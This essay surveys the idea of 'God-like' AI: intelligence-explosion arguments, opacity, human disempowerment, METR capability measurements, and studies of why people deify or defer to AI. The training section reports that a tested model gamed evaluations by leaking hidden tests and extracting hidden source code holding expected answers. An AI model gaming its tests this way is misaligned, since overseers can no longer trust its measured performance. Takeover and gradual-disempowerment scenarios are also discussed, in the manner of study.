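# God-like and Incomprehensible AI, and the Worry About Human Disempowerment

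## What "God-like", "incomprehensible" and "disempowered" mean

"God-like AI" means an artificial intelligence that people credit with the kind of powers or authority they ascribe to gods, whether or not it has them. The phrase comes up mostly in discussions of superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. It is usually accompanied by the ideas that people could not understand such a system and that humanity could lose control of its own future because of it.

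Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups and co-author of the annual State of AI Report, popularized the phrase "God-like AI" in a Financial Times essay in April 2023. Longreads (2023), in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, quoted his warning that such an AI could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Hogarth preferred the term to AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any cognitive task that a person can do) because he thought the abbreviation didn't convey how large the change would be. He used "God-like" to describe the system's capability and to warn about it. He wanted companies to put more money into safety research, cooperate instead of racing, and accept some government oversight.

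The underlying idea is much older. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1966, often cited as 1965) turned this into a short argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Such a machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. Good added the condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which is odd because the method of control is supposed to come from the machine that needs controlling.

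The step from "could design a better machine" to "explosion" is shaky. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the process slows down, and Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, grants that diminishing returns could undermine the feedback. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, called the explosion theoretical and not yet empirically validated. A little more evidence came in November 2026, when METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI systems, released a heavily redacted study. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the study claimed that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If the estimate holds, the feedback is real, but Good's explosion would also need the speed-up to keep growing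 from one generation of machines to the next, which a single estimate cannot show.

### Three separate claims

People may come to regard an AI as a god, an AI may be beyond human understanding, and humanity may lose control of its future. Each of these claims can be true even if the other two are false, but writers often treat them as one claim, as Hogarth's sentence nearly does.

Deification means treating an AI as divine, in belief, worship or obedience. It depends mostly on the people and may require very little of the machine. People have prayed to statues even though the carvers knew exactly how they were made. In a milder case from the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a chat program that worked largely by turning its users' sentences back on them as questions. *There's No I in AI* (2026), a talk on why people see minds in such programs, retells how a departmental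 secretary trying it out asked Weizenbaum to leave the room so that she could talk to it personally. Weizenbaum knew exactly how the program worked, and it controlled nothing. Confiding in a program is far from worshipping it, and the secretary may have found it mysterious, but the case shows that people can have strong regard for a machine even when its maker understands it.

A system is opaque when people cannot follow its workings, in practice or in principle. Programs that predict the folded shape of a protein are an example. Bales notes that they far exceed human ability at the task. They rely on neural networks whose inner steps biologists cannot retrace. Biologists still use the predictions and compare them with laboratory measurements, and nobody worships the programs or is controlled by them.

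People can lose control without revering AI or finding it mysterious. A group of humans might use AI systems to seize power for themselves, a possibility that Bales mentions before turning to his own subject. The rest of humanity would lose its say even if the group's engineers understood every part of the software. Because some humans would still be in control, this would be a loss for nearly everyone but not for the species. The species as a whole could lose control if governments and firms handed one post after another to dull, well-documented software until no person held a post that mattered.

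The claims can also reinforce one another. Bales mentions a world that AI has made so complex that people struggle to understand it and therefore struggle to shape it.

### Predicting, explaining and checking

"Understanding" covers several abilities, including predicting, explaining and checking, and much confusion comes from not saying which one is meant. A pharmacist can predict what two paracetamol tablets will do to a fever, and anyone with a thermometer can check whether the fever came down. Nobody can fully explain the effect, because pharmacologists still argue about how the drug works. People take it anyway because prediction and checking work well enough in this case.

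A person can also have one of these abilities without the others. A doctor may know how a drug acts and still fail to predict which patient will get a rash. If somebody swallows an unlabelled pill, a thermometer can still measure their temperature afterwards, even though nobody could have predicted or explained the result. But a check covers only what it measures. After a paracetamol overdose, a patient can feel fairly well for a day while their liver suffers serious damage, which a thermometer won't detect.

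Strictly, comprehending a system means being able to explain why it does what it does. People who call advanced AI incomprehensible may mean that no one can explain it, which is already true of much of what current models do. They may instead mean that no one can predict it, or that no one can tell whether its answers are right. These are much stronger claims, and they matter more for control because people manage many things they can't explain. Doctors, for example, prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work. But a drug acts the same way whether or not it is being tested, and no one can simply assume that an AI system will too.

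### How engineers train a neural network

AI's behavior is hard to explain because of how AI is built. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so anyone who wants to know why it did something can look for the line responsible. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, is a huge collection of adjustable numbers. When the network is given text, the text is converted into numbers too. The network then does multiplication and addition through many layers to produce a score for every word (or piece of a word) that might come next.

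The adjustable numbers start out random, so the first guesses are nonsense. An automatic procedure compares each guess with the actual next word. For every number in the network, it works out whether raising or lowering it slightly would have made the error smaller, and nudges the number in that direction. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

Text contains many patterns that such a procedure can learn. *There's No I in AI* gives the example of the first chapter of James Joyce's *Ulysses*, in which about 9% of the 40,409 characters are the letter "e" and only 24 are an "x". A program that had only those counts would guess the next letter better than chance. Longer patterns improve the guesses, and with enough text and adjustable numbers, the guesses come to depend on grammar, facts and, to some extent, steps of reasoning.

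Companies then usually train the network further by reinforcement learning. The network attempts tasks, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to a high score. Newsroom America reports that this has driven recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to appear, such as when choosing a new research direction.

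El Louadi and Ben Romdhane describe models made in this way as "cultivated". The engineers know how the network was made and can print out every number in it, but they can't explain what the numbers do together. The same paper cautions that this kind of opacity mainly reflects the complexity of the networks and does not prove that the machine is conscious or has a strategy of its own.

Training also explains why alignment is a problem. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people intend or value ("pursues" describes behaviour, not feelings). Training strengthens behaviour that scores well, but the score is only a stand-in for what the engineers wanted. METR (2026) found examples of this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In one task, the model packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.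 In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Both methods can raise a score without doing the task that the score was meant to measure.

### Power and disempowerment

Saying that humanity could lose control means that it could lose power, and "power" needs a definition that fits machines as well as people. Bales, following the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, defines power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal. Examples include money and control of computing hardware or energy generation, because having more of these helps with almost any project.

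Bales then separates several things that people could lose:

- In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people, meaning that they can get people to do what they otherwise would not. Power over others is not always illegitimate: a basketball coach who drills a team with its consent, and for its benefit, does not dominate it.
- In incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter, friendships and meaningful things to do.
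- In disenfranchisement, humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

A population could have plenty to eat and good company and still have no say over where society is going. It would be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, so a pleasant future does not by itself settle the worry about control.

In most of the debate, human disempowerment means humanity's lasting loss of the ability to steer its own future. It is closest to what Bales calls disenfranchisement, but it is also permanent. A country that elects a bad government normally gets another chance, and the fear about AI is that humanity would not. AI systems might also shape what people believe and prefer, so that humans still make the decisions, but in the way the systems have led them to. Bales does not count this borderline case as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues.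 Reverence for a machine would matter most in this case.

Disempowerment could be sudden or gradual. In the sudden case, AI systems would rapidly seize control. Most of the older literature pictured the danger this way, and Bales examines AI takeover. In the gradual case, AI would replace people step by step in the economy, the state and culture. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think this could happen without hostile machines or any single breakthrough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that technical progress in AI continues without interruption.

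### How capable current systems are

Both routes depend on what the machines can do, and the most widely quoted measure of that is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems software tasks that human experts have also done, and uses the humans' times as a measure of difficulty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a system should succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had reached about 16 hours. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),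 appeared on 20 November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially while models lag on judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

The horizon estimates are uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, and its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The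 rate of growth looks more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time might still be biased if stronger human testers did the harder tasks, but testing this would require more data from METR.

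Agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, 46% of research tasks that take a human two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. The October figures are still well below what a benchmark horizon of twelve or sixteen hours would suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that the benchmark charts badly mislead and that the gap between them and real work is widening. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on forecasts that several people revised that November, still sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027. The OpenAI figures do not settle the question, because the agents fail at most half-day research tasks but have improved very quickly within a year.

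## Why people come to see AI as a god

People who compare AI to a god usually judge it by their experience of using chatbots, which have several qualities that religions often ascribe to gods. Few of these people have looked at benchmarks, which show that AI agents fail at most half-day research tasks and are far from all-powerful.

### What invites the comparison

A chatbot seems to know everything. The same program will explain a tax form, a line of Sanskrit and a rash, and most users can check only a small part of what it tells them. It nearly always answers, and may give a confident guess when a person would admit to not knowing. It also replies in full sentences within seconds, at any hour, which people who pray rarely experience.

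A chatbot has no body that could tire, go hungry or grow old, and it can hold private conversations with huge numbers of people at once. Users see only their questions and its answers, and even the engineers can explain little of what happens in between. Neil McArthur, a philosopher at the University of Manitoba, listed similar godlike traits in a 2023 article for The Conversation. He predicted that sects that worship AI would appear within years or even months.

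None of these qualities requires the system to be right or to have power over the world. Search engines already had most of them and, apart from a parody "Church of Google", attracted no worshippers. Chatbots add conversation. They write "I", refer back to what the user said earlier, and seem to take an interest.

### From seeing a mind to feeling awe

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that people see human qualities in things that aren't human because they know much more about human minds than about other mechanisms, and use that knowledge first. People do this more, they argued, when they are lonely or when they badly want to explain or predict something, since "it wants" and "it thinks" are easy explanations when the real cause is hidden. A chatbot suits all of these conditions because it writes fluent English, has no visible mechanism and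 is available all night, and Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy even with a much cruder program.

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued in *Faces in the Clouds* (1993) that religion grew out of the habit of seeing minds in things. It is safer to mistake a boulder for a bear than a bear for a boulder, so people err towards seeing someone there, including behind storms and bad luck. This is hard to test, and people often treat things as if they had minds without worshipping them, as when they plead with a car that won't start.

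Awe may partly explain why people come to see AI as a god. In 2003, the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt described awe as the response to something so vast that it doesn't fit a person's existing picture of the world. Suppose someone believes only a creature with feelings can write a love poem, and then watches a computer write one. They can decide that writing a love poem doesn't require feelings after all, which is easier if they know roughly how the program works. If they keep their old belief, the machine seems to have feelings or to be doing magic.

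Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested this line of thought in seven studies. They found that people with lower AI literacy (knowledge of AI, as measured by a test) tend to have greater receptivity (willingness to use it). Most people expect the opposite. Of 301 people the researchers asked online, 64% predicted that those who know more about AI would want to use it more, and all 36 executives they asked at a large European insurer said they would aim AI products at customers who know more.

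In one study, 1,006 American adults, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, took a 25-question test about AI. They also rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and said whether they would rather have a human or an AI do each of five jobs, including inventing a recipe and coming up with a funny story. On average, people who got ten fewer questions right leaned about one point further towards the AI on a seven-point scale, and their rating of AI as magical was about 0.9 points higher.

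In another of the studies, 1,000 people answered questions about awe, including whether thinking about AI gave them goosebumps. Those who scored lower on the literacy test reported more awe and saw more magic in AI, but they also thought it less capable and feared it more. This contradicts the simple explanation that people who know little about AI revere it because they overrate its powers. Their responses are closer to what the theologian Rudolf Otto described in 1917, when he wrote that the holy both frightens and attracts people, although he was writing about God and the participants were answering questions about products and services.

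The best evidence that magic matters comes from the last study. Some participants judged tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as a sense of humour, and others judged tasks that don't, such as calculation. People who knew less about AI were keener to hand over the first kind of task to AI, while people who knew more were keener to hand over the second. This reversal suggests that low literacy doesn't simply make people eager for technology in general.

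These findings are limited evidence about deification. The researchers couldn't assign people a level of AI literacy, so something else associated with low scores might explain the link with receptivity, though the link remained after they controlled for general knowledge and enthusiasm for technology. In the study of American adults, the sense of magic accounted for only somewhere between a tenth and a third of that link. A comparison of 27 countries found a similar link, but it measured literacy partly by counting AI job titles and online courses, which is a rough guide to what ordinary people know. None of the questions mentioned a god, and letting a program invent dinner because it feels magical is far from worshipping it.

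### Belief in AI and belief in astrology

If awe at AI resembles religious or magical belief, people who believe in other hidden forces should be more inclined to believe in AI. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) tested this in an experiment with 238 people. Participants filled in questionnaires about their star sign and personality, then played a simulated investment game. Each then read predictions about their own future investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology and personality psychology. The researchers had made up all the predictions, giving half of the participants good news and half bad news.

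People found the made-up predictions convincing. In the study's reference group, the AI's positive predictions scored about 5.1 out of 7 for validity, and astrology's scored 0.66 points lower. Participants who believed the horoscope also tended to believe the AI, as did those who believed more strongly in the paranormal. Paranormal belief scores ranged from 15 to 95, and a score 40 points higher corresponded to a validity rating roughly 0.8 points higher. A more analytic style of thinking made no clear difference. Participants rated negative predictions more than a point less valid than positive ones, whatever the source, so they were partly judging whether they liked what they read.

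Lee and colleagues call the pattern "rational superstition", a somewhat stronger label than their data support. The same people rated all three sources on the same scales, so anyone who tends to give high ratings will seem to believe in both astrology and AI. Participants also had a decent reason to trust the AI that they didn't have for astrology, because they had just played an investment game and software could learn something about a player's habits from the moves. The Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept vague statements as accurate descriptions of themselves, could explain much of the rest of their belief. The study does make it likely that some people judge AI with the same habits of mind that they bring to horoscopes, but it can't show how many do so or how strongly.

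Lee and colleagues also found that familiarity with AI didn't protect people, which seems to clash with the literacy results. But participants in the astrology experiment reported how familiar they were with AI, while Tully and colleagues tested people's AI literacy. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may feel familiar with it and have no idea how it works.

### How many people say "god"

Neither set of experiments included a question about whether AI is like a god. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to counting how many people make that comparison. The researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans a month over twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, asked each one to complete the sentence "AI is like ...", and kept 11,790 answers. A program grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors.

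| Metaphor | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 1,233 | 10% |
| Brain | 1,187 | 10% |
| Search engine | 1,029 | 9% |
| Genie, wizard or fortune-teller | 498 | 4% |
| God | 141 | 1% |
| Character from folklore | 78 | 1% |
| Thief | 57 | 0.5% |

About one American in a hundred compared AI to a god, and about 6% made some kind of supernatural comparison, including to genies and fairy godmothers. Some of the "god" answers were plain praise ("AI is like a God because It knows everything"), but others were critical. One respondent described a deity with enough data to make grand decisions and no empathy for the individuals they affect. Another used the term as a warning, as Hogarth does, calling AI the biggest threat to human existence besides nuclear proliferation because people underestimate "Godlike intelligence".

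The god metaphor became more common over the period, with a correlation of about 0.65 between its monthly share and time. But this trend is based on 141 answers over twelve months, or about a dozen a month, so a few people could have changed it. The broader shifts in how Americans saw AI are more reliable because they are based on all of the answers. Metaphors that made AI human-like rose by 34% and the warmth they expressed rose by 41%, while the competence they expressed fell by 8%.

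People who compared AI to a god also trusted it more and were more willing to use it. The trust questions asked whether AI would be accurate, safe and good for most people, and the questions on use included whether the person would depend on AI's decisions. The link held after the researchers accounted for age, gender, race, how much each person used AI, and how warm and competent the metaphor was. However, all 20 metaphors together explained only another 3% of the differences in trust beyond what use and demographics explained. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the direction of cause is unclear. Thinking of AI as a god may make people trust it, or people who already trust it may pick a flattering comparison.

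### Churches, art projects and private revelations

A few people have founded organisations around the idea of AI as a god. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded Way of the Future in California in 2015, and it came to public notice in 2017. It was a tax-exempt, non-profit religious corporation, and he led it without pay. Its stated mission was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". The reasoning was that a machine far more intelligent than people would arrive sooner or later, and that people who acknowledged it as divine would get along with it better.

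Levandowski's church is the case of deification most relevant so far to the worry about human disempowerment. He told Wired in 2017 that he wanted a peaceful transfer of control over the planet "from humans to whatever", whereas most people who expect such a transfer want to prevent it. The church had little visible influence. He closed it in 2021 and gave its funds, about $170,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil-rights organisation. The sum hadn't changed since 2017, which suggests the church received few donations. When he reopened it in 2023, he said that "a couple thousand people" wanted a spiritual connection with AI through it, but that is his own figure and doesn't show how many took part. Some commentators wondered whether the church was a joke or a tax arrangement.

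Theta Noir is even harder to classify. It began in 2020 as a music and performance project and grew to include symbols, videos and live rituals for MENA, an imagined future AI. The group says MENA will become a kind, all-powerful overlord and end inequality. On its website, the group describes all of this as performance art that offers "speculative counter-myths" about AI, but Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, classifies it as a new religious movement. Both descriptions could be right, since a ritual can affect people who came for the art. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of its followers.

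Since 2025, journalists have described a less organised and probably more common kind of belief in AI as a god. In May of that year, Rolling Stone published interviews with people whose partners or relatives had come to believe that ChatGPT was revealing cosmic truths to them. One woman said her partner first claimed that the bot was teaching him to talk to God, then that the bot was God, and finally that he himself was God. Such beliefs develop without a founder or doctrine, in private conversations with a program that tends to go along with whatever the user says.

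Counts of these cases are very unreliable. Journalists find them through worried families, who don't contact them about mild cases. Some of the people are ill, and people with psychosis built delusions around radio and television long before chatbots existed, so it is often unclear what the chatbot contributed. Researchers have started to examine chat logs, including in a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, but a log doesn't show what a person believes after the conversation ends.

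Far more people use AI for spiritual purposes than belong to any AI church. In an NPR/Ipsos poll reported in September 2026, 11% of American AI users said they had sought spiritual guidance from AI, 6% said they currently did, and 13% had used it to generate prayers. These uses don't necessarily mean that people see AI as a god, since someone who has a chatbot draft a prayer still addresses the prayer to God.

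### How scholars of religion read it

In a 2020 article, Singler examined religious-sounding language that doesn't belong to any religion, in Twitter posts by people who said they had been "blessed by the algorithm", for example when a platform showed their work to a large audience or sent them good jobs. Most were at least half joking. Singler argues that the joke comes easily because the situation resembles an old one, in which an unseen power hands out good and bad fortune by rules that the people subject to it can't understand. She takes this as evidence against the common view that religious ways of thinking fade as technology advances.

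In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, another scholar of religion, argued that popular books by roboticists and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In these books, the present is full of suffering and death, a great transformation is near, and afterwards minds will live on in better bodies or as software. On this reading, the writers fitted machines into an existing religious story. Geraci also thought that the story helped to win prestige and funding for the field. His comparison describes the shape of the predictions well, but it doesn't show whether they are true. A forecast can resemble the Book of Revelation and still turn out right, and Good's argument about machines that design better machines depends on whether machines can do that.

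McArthur is the most welcoming of the three. He expected AI religions to be less hierarchical than older ones, because every follower could talk to the deity directly and no priest could claim special access. He thought a tolerant society should respect these religions as it respects other faiths, while watching for chatbots that tell followers to do harm. His prediction about hierarchy looks doubtful, because the company that owns the model can rewrite its instructions overnight or withdraw it altogether, and few priesthoods have had that much control over what their god says.

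### Idolatry and imitation

Many religious critics call the worship of AI idolatry. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence, applies the term to putting a human artefact in God's place. It adds that AI may tempt people more than the old idols did, because the idols in the Psalms have mouths but cannot speak, whereas AI speaks, or at least gives the illusion of speaking. According to the note, people made AI, trained it on human writing and keep it running with human labour, so those who worship it end up worshipping humanity and becoming slaves to their own work. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, posted in September, the blogger religionprof (2026) shares this concern, arguing that the danger is less that AI will wake up and rebel than that humans will "treat the work of their hands as divine".

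A follower of Levandowski could answer that a future AI won't be the work of human hands, because machines will have designed it. This would matter little to the Vatican. In Christian teaching, God is the creator and everything else is a creature, no matter how capable it is or who built it, so a superintelligence would be a creature too. The two sides disagree about what makes something a god, and testing the machine's abilities couldn't settle that.

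Pope Leo XIV has mostly dealt with more practical cases. In 2025 he refused to authorize an artificial version of himself that would have given people private audiences online. In February 2026 he advised priests not to use AI to write their sermons, and that May he set out his concerns about the technology at length in the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*. The problem in the first two cases is that a machine stands in for a person whose words are supposed to carry religious authority, not that anyone is worshipping it.

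Some Hindus have made a related objection that differs from the Christian charge of idolatry. Das, Kundu and colleagues interviewed 15 Hindus in Bangladesh between 2024 and 2026 for *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026). Images made by human hands are an ordinary part of devotion for many Hindus, and some interviewees welcomed AI pictures. One man said that worshippers should picture their chosen deity clearly in meditation, and that AI gives people who can't paint a way to do this.

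The same man objected strongly to videos in which a deity talks to the viewer and to apps in which Krishna supposedly answers questions. He argued that meeting a deity is meaningful because it comes after years of discipline, and that a version on demand "borders on blasphemy". Another had seen videos in which Krishna recites lines about teenage love that appear nowhere in the Gita. He used to laugh at such fake quotations, but laughing at one delivered with a realistic face and voice felt like laughing at the god. A third described clips in which the goddess Lakshmi threatens bad luck to anyone who doesn't share them. The sample of fifteen people is too small to represent Hindus in general, and Das and colleagues recruited them partly through social media posts in their own personal networks. None of the participants treated AI itself as a god. They worried that people would mistake a program's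 output for a god's words, which could give a machine religious authority even if no one saw it as a god.

### Do AI companies encourage the belief?

Critics often blame the industry for the view of AI as a god, and some of its language does sound religious or magical. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Financial Times that his company's one real product was "magic intelligence in the sky". Lee and colleagues complain of stories about AI that Silicon Valley executives "evangelize". The industry also has a commercial motive. Tully and colleagues suggest that firms could stress the magic of their products to attract customers who know little about AI, and they warn that explaining the technology may make it less appealing. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) concede in a summary for the American Marketing Association, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It*, that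 talk of magic may also lead consumers to overestimate what AI can do.

So the companies have a reason to talk this way, and some of them do, but these studies don't establish that the talk produces the belief. None of them ran an experiment that showed some people an advertisement presenting AI as magical and others a dull one, then measured how much authority they granted the AI. The metaphor survey offers only weak support. The god comparison became more common during a period of heavy promotion, but if boasts about near-divine ability were driving public opinion, people should also have come to see AI as more competent. Instead, they came to see it as less competent and warmer. This suggests that the way chatbots treat users matters at least as much as what companies say about AI. Companies are responsible for that too, because they decide whether a chatbot writes "I", gives compliments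 and asks how the user's day went.

Defenders of the industry can also reply that "god" is usually a figure of speech. The metaphor survey asked for metaphors, and the 1,233 people who answered "tool" did not mean a physical tool. Hogarth used "God-like" as a warning. Most people who thank the algorithm on social media don't pray to it. This reply is correct about most of the talk, and it is a good reason not to treat the 1% as worshippers.

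Figures of speech may still affect how people think. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read about crime as a "virus" leaned more towards rehabilitation, and those who read about it as a "beast" towards punishment. But other researchers repeated the work in 2014 and did not find the effect, so this evidence is shaky. It also isn't always possible to tell a figure of speech from a belief. Levandowski told Wired that his AI would not be a god that makes lightning or causes hurricanes, and that he didn't know what else to call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. His explanation makes "god" sound like a metaphor, although he had already registered the church when he gave it.

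## How treating AI as an authority moves decisions away from people

People give up control over a decision when they defer to an AI, which means adopting its judgment in place of their own. What they call the AI, whether a god or a tool, doesn't determine whether they defer to it. A driver who follows the satnav without looking at the road signs defers to it, and so does a patient who takes whatever a chatbot recommends for a rash. Reverence may make people defer more, but they also defer because they are busy, unsure or easily persuaded.

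### Uyar's argument

Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, argues that people would come to see an artificial superintelligence (ASI) as godlike and would end up handing their decisions over to it. The argument has four steps:

1. A superintelligence would outperform people in nearly every field, and might rescue them from something they feared, such as a pandemic or a famine.
2. People who saw it succeed again and again would come to believe that it couldn't be wrong.
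3. They would then stop questioning its decisions, and politicians would happily leave the hardest ones to it, because that would spare them the responsibility.
4. Over time, people would lose the ability to think critically and decide for themselves.

Uyar calls the result a "technocratic theocracy". It would resemble a theocracy because people would obey decisions that nobody could explain to them, and it would be a technocracy because scientists and engineers would stand between the machine and the public. He expects people to lose their agency in a new social order, but he doesn't predict extinction.

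Uyar's everyday example of the second step is a calculator. People don't check a one-dollar calculator's answer when it multiplies two five-digit numbers, even though they know nothing about the chip inside. The example is a good one, but it also shows that trust can stay limited. People trust calculators with arithmetic because anyone can check the answers, and they don't extend that trust to decisions such as whom to marry. Uyar therefore has to explain why trust in a superintelligence would spread from questions it has answered well to every other question. He argues that its abilities would not be so narrowly limited.

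The third step doesn't require anyone to believe that the AI is infallible. A minister who thinks it is right nine times out of ten still has a reason to let it choose which hospital to close, because voters will then blame the AI. Uyar's conclusion is therefore more plausible than his argument for it, since avoiding blame is a much more common motive than worship.

### Knowing more and judging better

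Uyar imagines a superintelligence that has already ended a third world war and then announces "100 names to kill tomorrow for the greater good of future generations". He worries that people and politicians would go along with this because they'd assume the machine knows something they don't.

The announcement combines a prediction that these hundred deaths will make future people better off with a value judgment that killing a hundred people for that purpose is acceptable. If a machine has ended a world war, people have some reason to believe its predictions but much less reason to accept its value judgments, because a system could forecast wars very well while giving weight only to the total number of survivors. Uyar accepts that an ASI "would not inherently possess moral authority", but claims that people would grant it that authority anyway, without noticing that they had moved from trusting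 its predictions to accepting its value judgments.

Treating an AI as an authority on moral questions isn't always a mistake. Many moral disagreements are partly about facts. People who disagree about long prison sentences often disagree about whether the sentences deter anyone, so a machine that could answer that question ought to change some minds. A more intelligent system might also be better at spotting inconsistencies in a moral view. If there are moral truths that reasoning can discover, as many philosophers think, a better reasoner might discover more of them.

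But the system would also have to report what it had discovered and act on it, and high intelligence doesn't guarantee either. Very clever people can be cruel, and a model's training may reward something other than what is right. It is also hard to see how the system could establish a moral track record. Anyone can check a weather forecast against the next day's weather, but no similar observation would settle whether the hundred deaths were justified. Philosophers who think morality depends on what people themselves value would go further and say that handing over these questions changes what the questions are about.

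People seem more reluctant to accept AI as a moral authority than Uyar expects, at least when they know they are dealing with one. Medical Economics reported on research led by psychologists at the University of Kent, in which people facing ethical dilemmas preferred human advisers to AI advisers even when both gave identical advice. *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) described research in which participants rated AI answers to moral questions as more virtuous and trustworthy than human ones, but they gave these ratings before learning that a computer had written some of the answers. The two results suggest that people like the moral advice AI gives but distrust AI as an adviser.

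People who distrust AI may still be swayed by its advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the models' advice on everyday dilemmas changed their minds just as much. In another of the paper's experiments, a model's recommendation came with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than giving none, while absurd ones may have made it less persuasive. Participants seem to have accepted any answer that wasn't obviously silly, since good reasons should have made the advice more persuasive if they had been weighing them.

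The same experiments cast some doubt on Uyar's second step, because the researchers concluded that people decide whether to defer answer by answer, rather than by the model's past performance. But ending a world war might impress people more than anything psychologists can arrange in an online study.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covered 6,896 people in 12 countries and similarly found that people trusted human advisers more than AI, but still shifted their moral judgments towards the AI's advice. The shift was larger when the advice was deontological (based on duties and rules, such as a rule against killing) than when it was utilitarian (based on the greatest overall benefit). Uyar's hundred names are an extreme case of utilitarian advice, so the result suggests people would be least inclined to follow that kind of recommendation from a machine.

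Whether people defer to an AI also depends on whether it agrees with them. Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that participants' willingness to act on an AI's moral verdict depended on how well the case fitted their existing beliefs and on how positive they were about AI in general. This kind of deference leaves many decisions unchanged, because people mostly follow the advice they already wanted.

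### Thinking about God

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports that, in eight experiments with 2,462 people, participants led to think about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations on subjects including food, mutual funds and dental procedures. We might expect this result if people treat AI as an authority for religious reasons.

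Karataş and Cutright argued that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advisers. This explanation has little to do with seeing AI as divine. The researchers also tested whether people connect AI with God because both are mysterious, and found no support for the idea.

The effect has not held up well. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments, but not the other three, following the original procedures closely. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, records the outcome as a failure and gives correlations between 0.00 and 0.03 for four of the five, too small to tell apart from zero. In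 *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) pointed to how well participants had followed the instructions and to what they already thought of AI. Even so, an effect that disappears in five careful attempts is weak support for any theory about religion and AI.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, a preprint covering 695 Americans, found that more religious people were more open to seeking moral advice from AI. These were surveys, so they can't show that religion was the cause, and being open to advice is very different from obeying it.

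### What happens in real conversations

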